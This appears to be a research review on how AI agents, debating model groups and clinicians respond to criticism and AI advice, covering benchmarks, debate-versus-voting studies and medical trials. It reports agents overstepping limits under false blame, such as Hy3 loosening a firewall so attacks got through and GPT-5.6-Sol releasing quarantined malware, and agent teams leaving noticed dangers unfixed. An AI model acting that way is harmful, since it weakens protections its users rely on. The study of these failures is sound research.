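Across all 14 models, agents damaged correct work in 37% of runs. Mao and colleagues conclude that stronger models often do so after finding the evidence that supports the work. This describes 59% of the runs in which Sonnet 5 did damage, compared with 11% for MiniMax-M2.7. Sonnet's percentage is higher because it rarely did damage in any other way. As a share of all runs, the two models damaged work after finding the evidence about equally often. Sonnet, the stronger model, was better at acting on evidence, though still not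 reliable. When it had made full use of the evidence, it damaged the work 8% of the time, compared with 19% for MiniMax.

"Stronger" here also means scoring better on this benchmark, which isn't the same as being more capable in general. GPT-5.6-Sol came tenth of the 14.

### What made agents give in

How often agents damaged the work depended heavily on the source of the accusation. They did so in 54% of runs when the project's instruction file contained a false account of their past mistakes, 46% when a person blamed them directly, and 43% when the blame came from a document such as a forged security notice. The rate was 22% when the agent saw a misleading log or similar symptom, and 12% when nobody accused it and the doubts came only from its own earlier notes.

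Software that won't let an agent stop can also push it into a bad decision. In one task, a manager blames failed purchases on a firewall rule that is correctly blocking an attack on a database. Tencent's Hy3 first decided to keep the rule. But it was running in a loop that sent it back to work whenever it tried to finish before meeting its goal, and this kept happening because the purchase problem was unresolved. With no new evidence, Hy3 eventually changed the rule to record attacks without blocking them, and all ten attacks in the replay got through. Qwen-3.8-Max kept the rule in place.

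Agents were slightly more likely to damage work they had just done themselves (39% of runs) than work they had taken over (35%). But the two groups contained different tasks, so the gap may not be due to who did the work. The four models with the worst overall scores were more likely to damage work they had taken over.

Mao and colleagues also ran three of the models in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its session). The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model damaged the work.

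| | Claude Code | OpenCode | Codex | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 39.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.7 | 32.7 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 47.9 |

No harness was safest for all three models. Claude Code was the safest for Grok and the worst for MiniMax, while GPT-5.6-Sol did about the same amount of damage in all of them. Some of the differences may have little to do with the models' judgement. In one task, an operator wrongly blamed GPT-5.6-Sol for quarantining two suspected malware files. In both Claude Code and Hermes, the model told a helper agent to release them. The helper released them in Claude Code, but the Hermes run ended without any result from the helper, so the files stayed in quarantine and the run counted as undamaged.

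### Why false accusations can't show net accuracy

Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so the benchmark can measure how often agents break correct work but not how often they repair faulty work. An agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect harm score, but it would perform poorly on a team whose complaints were usually justified.

Suppose an agent damages 20% of the correct work it gets blamed for and repairs 80% of the faulty work. By the break-even formula, responding to blame increases the amount of correct work if more than 20% of the accusations are true. GPT-5.6-Sol damaged 48% of correct work, so with the same repair rate, more than 37.5% of the accusations would have to be true. The 80% is only an illustration, and real repair rates could be much lower when the agent can't check the complaint.

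The results may also not carry over to AI critics. The accusations came from colleagues, documents, logs and the agent's own notes, and an agent may defer more to a manager than to a reviewing model. Mao and colleagues designed the tasks so that the agent couldn't verify the complaint, whereas a code reviewer often identifies a fault that the agent can test for. The study also had no runs in which the agent kept working with no suggestion of a fault, so it is hard to say how much of the damage would have happened anyway.

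Mao and colleagues tried safeguards such as a rule that an agent must find new evidence before it reverses verified work. These greatly reduced the damage, but because of the same gap, the experiment can't show how many justified corrections they would have blocked.

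## Does criticism among several models beat one model working alone?

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard version of debate among models in 2023, and it has four steps:

1. Several models, often three, answer the question separately and give their reasoning.
2. Each model reads the other answers and the reasoning behind them.
3. Each model keeps or changes its answer. Steps 2 and 3 usually repeat at least once.
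4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues reported that debate made models more accurate at arithmetic and strategic reasoning. But the vote in step 4 can raise accuracy without any discussion. If three models each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. The gain was larger in *Hear Both Sides* (2026), where a plain vote raised accuracy on arithmetic from 42.0% to 59.2% in one test and from 58.0% to 97.2% in another.

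We can credit the discussion with improving accuracy only if debate beats a vote over the models' first answers. Ideally, it should also beat having the same models revise their answers separately, because a second attempt can help even without comments from other models.

### Debate against a plain vote

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared votes before and after debate in ten groups of three models, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each group debated for two rounds. The table shows the groups with three copies of the same model. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers for one model alone, then for a vote over three first answers, then for the vote after debate.

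| | Common-sense questions | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.8 → 75.6 → 74.8 | 82.6 → 81.4 → 82.2 | 93.2 → 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0 → 63.0 → 58.6 | 55.6 → 61.6 → 57.8 | 76.4 → 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6 → 44.4 → 39.4 | 34.0 → 33.6 → 24.4 | 34.2 → 43.6 → 46.4 |

The Llama results show why the choice of baseline matters. On all three sets of questions, debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a plain vote.

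Across the ten groups, debate scored below the vote in 21 of 30 comparisons and above it in nine. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, but all ten groups did worse with debate on the common-sense questions. Six groups did better with debate on school mathematics. The largest gain was 5.6 points, on the exam questions, by a group with one copy of each model.

Even that group scored only 63.4% after debate, while its best member, GPT-4o-mini, scored 82.6% alone. Five of the groups combined GPT-4o-mini with weaker models, and in 15 comparisons they beat GPT-4o-mini alone only once, by 1.4 points.

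Wynn and colleagues also found that models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it, and models that kept a right answer in the first round often gave it up in the second. Telling the models that they would be rewarded only for correct answers didn't reduce these changes from right to wrong.

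Debate can also make a group of models less accurate at judging others' work. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models judged whether other models' answers were right, and debate lowered their accuracy in every configuration tested.

### Debate against separate revision

*The Cost of Consensus* compared its debates among ten copies of a model with separate self-correction, in which the copies also revised their answers twice and voted but never saw one another's reasoning. The tests were GSM-Hard, school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and accounting. The last two columns show what happened to individual answers in the final round of debate.

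| | Debate | Separate revision | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard: Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard: Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard: Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU-Hard: Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard: Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| MMLU-Hard: Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

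Separate revision scored higher than debate in all six rows, though both of its leads with Llama could be due to chance. Its six-point lead with Qwen on MMLU-Hard also looks fragile, because debate scored 61.7% and separate revision 60.0% when the researchers raised the temperature, which made the model's answers vary more.

Ministral's drop in accuracy on GSM-Hard under debate is too large to dismiss. A vote over its first answers, before any discussion, was right 27.7% of the time, so debate did worse than a plain vote as well as worse than separate revision. In 56 of the 100 cases that separate revision solved and debate didn't, most of the ten copies had started with the right answer.

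The other copies' arguments may not be the only cause of the drop, because simply having more text to read seems to have lowered Ministral's accuracy. In a control condition that replaced those arguments with reasoning about unrelated problems, Ministral scored 31.3%, also far below the 48.3% it reached by revising separately.

Qwen lost accuracy in a different way. On GSM-Hard, it changed right answers to wrong ones about as often in debate (6.9%) as when revising separately (6.2%). A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, lost no right answers in the last round of debate but still finished with 58.6% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for separate revision. Its copies matched the group's previous most common answer 95% of the time. After debate, at least one copy had the right answer on 59.9% of problems, compared with 70.0% after separate revision. Debate seems to have led this model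 to correct fewer wrong answers, because the copies stopped exploring other answers.

The study also tried prompting a single copy of each model to work carefully and check its answer. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen scored 66.7% this way using 619 tokens (words or parts of words), while ten debating copies scored 60.7% using 17,401. All three models did better alone on that test. The paper says a single model given more room generally matches debate, but on GSM-Hard Qwen scored 43.5% alone, 15 points lower than in debate.

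### Agreement that adds little evidence

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found slightly better results for debate. Three copies of a small model exchanged full arguments for three rounds. Compared with a vote over the first answers, debate gained 1.2 points for both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Llama's gain could easily be due to chance.

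But debate also made the groups more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Unanimous errors were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the copies reconsidered separately. This matters to anyone who skips further checking when the copies agree.

Batra and colleagues measured the lost independence with a formula for the number of effective voters:

effective voters = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ measures how correlated the three copies are in whether they answer correctly. The group counts as three voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the copies initially disagreed, the group counted as 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after separate reflection.

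When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. A plain vote would have given the same answer in those cases, which also helps explain why debate gained so little over voting.

Models often seem to settle on an answer before they weigh the arguments in writing. Batra and colleagues made Qwen choose immediately after it read the other answers. When Qwen later changed its answer, this immediate choice already matched the new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. The arguments it read still mattered, because a peer's reasoning with the final answer removed shifted Qwen's preferences more than twice as much as the answer alone did.

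### Can a model tell which corrections to reject?

A group would do better if its members accepted good corrections and rejected bad ones. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) gives a simple reason why this is hard. A revision can break an answer only if the first answer was right, and any change to a right answer breaks it, so the harmful revisions are exactly those made to right answers. A filter that relies on the model's own signals, such as its stated confidence, can therefore identify harmful revisions only as well as those signals show whether the first answer was right.

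In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched after receiving the answers of three peers, which had all chosen the reverse. A filter could have blocked that change only by correctly determining which way heat flows.

Hu tested how well signals from a model predict whether its own answers are right, mainly using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about school science and common misconceptions. Each model then received the number of peers that had chosen a different option, sometimes with the peers' average confidence, and answered again. The signals predicted whether the first answers were right with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, distinguishing harmful revisions from other revisions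 was no easier than predicting whether first answers were right. The exception was based on only 35 revisions.

Several attempts to do better failed. Combining three measures of confidence worked no better than using the best one alone, and a classifier that read the model's written reasons for changing its answer did no better than chance. Hu also altered the models' internal activity to make them more or less confident in their first answers. This changed how often they revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. Using a larger model didn't remove the limit either. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.81 on the science questions and 0.67 on the misconceptions.

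An imperfect filter can improve accuracy. Suppose a group makes 100 revisions, of which 60 break right answers and 40 repair wrong ones, for a net loss of 20. A filter that blocks 80% of the harmful revisions and 40% of the repairs would leave 12 harmful revisions and 24 repairs, for a net gain of 12. A signal with an AUROC of about 0.78 could achieve that. Hu acknowledges that whether filtering raises accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and beneficial revisions, so the phrase "no brake" in the title is too strong.

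The range of 0.64 to 0.89 may also not apply to ordinary debates, because the peers in Hu's study gave only votes, not arguments. An argument can include something checkable, such as a mistake in a sum, which gives the model better evidence about whether its first answer was right. The logical point would still hold, but the limit could be higher.

Hu also let groups of models revise repeatedly in response to one another. On the misconception questions, groups whose members mostly began with the right answer agreed on it 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong did so 0% to 32% of the time. Increasing the group size from six to 24 made no difference. Groups of mixed models scored 60% to 66%, while their best member alone scored 71% to 77%.

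When most models in a group start with the wrong answer, a minority with the right answer rarely changes the result of the debate. These minorities lost 71% to 100% of the time, although each figure comes from between 5 and 21 questions. A plain vote would also go wrong in most of these groups, so the results don't show that debate is worse than voting.

Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers were divided. Hu argues that new information, such as a retrieved document or the result of a calculation, is a better remedy than disagreement, but didn't test this in the groups.

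### Tasks with rules that a critic can check

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested critique on problems where a program scores each solution, and found it much more useful on tasks with strict rules. In one set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a solution, reviewed it and revised it. On two mathematical problems where almost any well-formed solution earns some score, the first round of critique made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs (57%).

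On two problems with strict rules, the first critique made none of the 30 solutions worse. One problem was to fill a knapsack with the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, and the other was to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced. Picking the best of eight separate attempts never gave a valid solution to either problem. With critique, 47% of runs gave a valid solution to the knapsack problem and 73% to the number problem.

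That is a real success for critique, but the contrast between the two kinds of task partly reflects the quality of the first attempts. Almost none of the first attempts at the problems with strict rules were valid, so the critic could do very little damage. Most drafts on the other two already had something right that the critic could make worse.

In its conference abstract, *The Interaction Tax* attributes the 57% to different models converging on one answer. That can't be the explanation, because Gemini played every role in those runs. Other experiments mixed Gemini with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. On the knapsack problem, debates between different models produced a valid solution in ten of ten runs, compared with two of ten when one model debated itself. On the number problem, the mixed debates produced no valid solutions in ten runs, while the single model produced six.

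Ann and colleagues suggest that critics can easily spot and fix an overweight knapsack but struggle to find three evenly spaced numbers. This fits the mixed debates but not Gemini's reviews of its own work, which helped more on the number problem than on the knapsack.

They also conclude that reading one another's full solutions removes the variety that makes mixed teams useful. Across eight problems, three kinds of interaction did slightly better than independent attempts when every role used the same model, and slightly worse when the models differed. But the direct evidence that solutions converged is weak. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 in a set-up where the models never read one another's proposals and a final model combined them. In debates, the distance was 0.312.

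On average, none of the multi-model methods beat the best single-model method. That supports letting models work separately and then selecting a solution by its score, at least when a reliable scoring program exists.

### Do stronger models debate better?

Most of the models in these studies are small or old. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested some stronger ones as judges, before and after a debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.4%. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 92.93% to 95.96%, which could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed little.

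GPT-5.2's gain is the best evidence here that a stronger model can benefit from debate, but the gain is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and GPT-5.2 was one of four models tested. Under another system prompt, all four started with accuracy between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained about ten points and GPT-4o about seven, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Having more errors to correct evidently isn't enough for debate to help. These results compare accuracy before and after a debate, so they don't show whether using the same computation for a vote would have done as well.

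*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied criticism within teams of newer Claude models. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and stay within a budget. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Programs written by teams caught fewer cases than those written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 for two less capable models.

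Srinivasan and colleagues required a reviewer to approve each agent's work, but this didn't reliably close the gap. They tried dedicated reviewers, agents reviewing one another, and review by the team's manager. Telling reviewers to check the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. Teams using some models had fewer safety problems to begin with than teams using others, so good behaviour by one agent was also a poor guide to how a team would behave.

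These results show that mutual criticism can fail to fix a problem created by dividing up the work. They don't show that the reviews caused harm, since the teams already did worse than a single agent without any review. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, because a program that treats fewer patients also saves money.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent handles its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and less likely to fix dangers they had noticed. Differences in testing, noticing dangers and fixing them accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was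 responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file.

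## Does AI advice make people's decisions less accurate?

In most trials of AI advice, people see the AI's answer before they decide. In a few, they answer first, then see the AI's answer and can change theirs. Even fewer test a true critique, in which the AI comments on the person's answer.

The timing of AI advice affects what a trial can measure. When people answer before seeing the advice, researchers can count how many wrong answers people then corrected and how many right answers they changed to wrong ones. When the advice arrives during the decision, there is no first answer to compare with, as with interrupted agents, so the trial needs a comparison group without AI. Timing may also affect how people behave. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred more to a model's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own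 view.

### When the advice is wrong

People tend to favour suggestions from automated systems, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. While the radiologists were deciding on each mammogram, the system showed them a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings. The suggestions were correct for ten training mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists categorised correctly.

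| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high.

But these figures don't show whether the advice made the radiologists less accurate overall. As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the experiment didn't include any readings without AI. The radiologists would have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway, and correct suggestions may have helped them with some of the other 28.

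The net effect depends on how often the advice is wrong. In this experiment it was wrong 30% of the time, and inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of the mammograms overall. If they responded the same way to a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would be right on about 77%. If they would score 70% alone, the advice would help them as long as fewer than about 16% of the suggestions were wrong. If they would score 75% alone, the limit would be about 8%. The real limits may be lower, because people may check a more reliable system less carefully and so catch fewer of its errors.

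A later study looked at cancers that the AI had missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Eye-tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at these cases. This result, too, covers only cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

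Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations while deciding, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

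All of these physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training didn't fully protect them from bad advice. But both groups in the trial used AI, one with good advice and the other with bad, so the trial can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in the recommendations of a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the 72 physicians received warnings about how accurate the advice was likely to be, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9). This trial also had no group working without AI.

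Better evidence that wrong advice can turn right answers into wrong ones comes from a simulation that measured how accurate 223 healthcare professionals were without AI. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

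### Trials with a group that had no AI

Four randomised trials compared people who had a language model's help with people who didn't. The trials didn't control whether the model's advice was right or wrong, so they measure its net effect.

- **Kidney disease.** Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, had 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists, diagnose complex written cases. In the AI group, 53 physicians answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise. The other 44 had no AI.
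- **Radiology.** Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Three groups saw advice from GPT-4 while deciding, each in a different format, and a fourth group had no AI.
- **Consultations.** Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation.
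- **General diagnosis.** Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked on cases. The others had only conventional resources.

| Trial | When the AI's advice appeared | Difference from the group without AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | After a first answer | +20.3 points (odds ratio 2.8, 1.5 to 5.2) |
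| Spitzer and colleagues: diagnosis with little or no explanation | During the decision | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Spitzer and colleagues: five possible diagnoses | During the decision | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Spitzer and colleagues: step-by-step explanation | During the decision | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | During the decision | +12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6) |
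| Goh and colleagues | During the decision | +2 points (−4 to 8) |

None of the six comparisons showed a loss. Three showed no clear gain either, and their intervals include losses of up to about four points. The gains aren't directly comparable. Bentegeac and colleagues and Cusacovich and colleagues counted an answer as right if any of three diagnoses was correct, and their unaided groups had no AI or reference material. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the doctors without GPT-4 had other resources, which may be one reason the model added so little.

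Clinicians using conventional resources don't always match the accuracy of those working with an AI, though. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for clinicians to collaborate with an AI. Bentegeac and colleagues report that clinicians reached 85% accuracy with one and 82% with the other, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources.

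The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses came closest to losing accuracy. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their own in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little explanation did so in 25% to 31% of cases, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30%. These percentages come from few cases, since GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

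Spitzer and colleagues also report that, after adjusting for factors such as decision time and the length of the AI's output, the group shown five AI diagnoses did 4.8 points worse than the group without AI (1.5 to 8.1). This adjusted result is hard to interpret because the group without AI had no AI output, and the lists of five were the longest format on average. Adjusting for length can therefore remove part of the effect the trial was meant to measure. The unadjusted gain of 2.5 points is the better estimate.

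A person who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it independently. Cusacovich and colleagues could check this because their assistant also generated suggestions when doctors couldn't see them. In consultations where its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they couldn't. Most of the matches would probably have happened anyway, because the same cases often mislead both doctors and models. The 17-point difference may be due to chance (p = 0.09) or to over-reliance, where people follow wrong advice when they would have been right alone. Some doctors who followed the wrong advice might also have given a different wrong diagnosis without it.

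The assistant still raised accuracy overall, but an independent group needs to confirm the result because the paper's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### How many right answers did people give up?

Bentegeac and colleagues recorded physicians' answers before and after the advice, so their trial also shows where the gain came from. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the physician's first answer was wrong, and the physicians corrected 85 of these (48%). In the 69 cases where the physician was right at first and GPT-5 was wrong, only one physician switched to a wrong answer.

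The 1.4% breakage rate doesn't measure how well physicians resist bad advice. The 69 answers seem to be all the right first answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 was also right and the physician had no reason to change. With only 69 answers, the true rate could also be nearly 8%.

Overall, the physicians corrected about 43% of their wrong first answers. If they also changed 1.4% of their correct first answers to wrong ones, the advice would lower accuracy only for physicians whose first answers were wrong in fewer than about 3% of cases. If they changed 8%, that threshold would be about 15%. In the trial, about 75% of first answers in the AI group were wrong, far above both thresholds.

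The trial itself may have caused some of those errors. Before they saw any suggestions, physicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group that never had AI. The gap could be chance, or physicians may put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming. Either way, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within the AI group overstates the benefit. The 20-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure.

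*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides a larger set of before-and-after records, drawn from seven studies of clinicians. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The paper lists how often every combination of right and wrong occurred, which is enough to calculate the repair, breakage and break-even rates.

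| Study | Clinicians' first answers | AI alone | Final decisions | Repair rate | Breakage rate | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 13% | 2.7% | 17% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 21% | 2.4% | 10% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 79% | 9.3% | 11% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 27% | 3.4% | 11% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 2.0% | 10% |
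| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 30% | 4.4% | 13% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 44% | 8.8% | 17% |

Clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than their first answers in all seven studies. They changed some right answers to wrong ones, but they started with enough wrong answers that their corrections outnumbered their new errors. The difference was small for the knee scans, with 47 corrections and 32 new errors in 1,548 decisions. If clinicians had started out right on 95% of cases, and had changed the same shares of their right and wrong answers, they would have become less accurate in every study.

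The colorectal study shows that an AI can help people who are more accurate than it is. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and the clinicians alone 77%, but together they were right 80% of the time. The clinicians gave up 36% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they accepted 77% of the AI's corrections when they were wrong themselves, and these gains outweighed the losses.

Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and the counts for the three smallest are higher than expected from the numbers of clinicians and cases in the paper. None of the figures separates the effect of advice from that of a second look. In the colorectal study, 245 of the 1,072 repairs came in cases where the AI was also wrong, so clinicians can't have made those repairs by copying its answer.

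### Ignoring good advice

In four of the seven studies, clinicians with AI were less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people who rely too much on a strong AI stop correcting its mistakes.

In those four studies, clinicians seem to have fallen short of the AI mainly because they ignored it when it was right. Those whose first answer was wrong rejected the AI's correct advice 1,339 times. Clinicians abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 169 times.

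In other trials too, AI alone was more accurate than physicians who had access to it. GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1% of the kidney cases, about 20 percentage points more than the physicians who could see its suggestions. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who had access to it (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

Radiologists can also give an AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did, but its advice produced no average gain because they underweighted it. The advice helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist wasn't. It made the radiologists worse when the AI was uncertain, so an average of zero can include both gains and losses.

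People who ignore good AI advice miss a chance to be more accurate, but they do no worse than they would have alone. Over-reliance can make them less accurate, because they may give up a correct answer to follow wrong advice. Researchers need to count the two kinds of mistake separately in a trial to tell which one needs fixing.

### AI in cancer screening

The largest trial in this area found a clear benefit. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists who had AI support during the reading or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, and Sánchez gives the main figures with their intervals.

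| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |

The second row shows that the radiologists didn't find more cancers simply by raising more false alarms. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the AI caused radiologists to miss more cancers.

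The Swedish trial's results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. Their experiment measured what happens when the advice is wrong, and the radiologists in the Swedish trial may well have followed some wrong advice too. Very few women in a screening programme have cancer, so an AI can be right about nearly all of them, whereas Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made 30% of their suggestions wrong. AI support in the Swedish trial also cut the reading workload by 44%, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from radiologists acting on the AI's advice.

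Older software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, known as computer-aided detection, had a worse record. Several studies found that it could impair radiologists' performance (Imaging Technology News, 2023). This is a good reason to test each new system in use rather than assume that the Swedish result applies to all of them.

AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, software marked possible adenomas during the examination. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other, of 1,058.

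However, advice may make people less accurate when they later work without it. Another study that Sánchez reviews found that doctors detected adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so something else may have caused the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a trial comparing aided doctors with unaided ones could fail to show it, or even make it look like a benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors would have got worse.

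### Worse than the AI, or worse than the person alone?

Two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues combine results from hundreds of experiments, many of them outside medicine. The 2024 analysis covers 106 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The 2026 analysis covers generative AI. The table gives the average difference, measured in standard deviations.

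| People with AI, compared with... | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The person or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In the 2024 analysis, people with a stronger AI did 0.74 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone. So negative numbers like those in the second row don't mean that advice harmed people's decisions, as the hotel-review experiment also showed.

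An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians, having physicians correct its errors is likely to make its performance worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay relies partly on the 2024 meta-analysis. The essay's argument supports letting the AI decide alone, but it gives no reason to think that a physician who must make the decision would do better without AI advice. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the question: one runs an AI health company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

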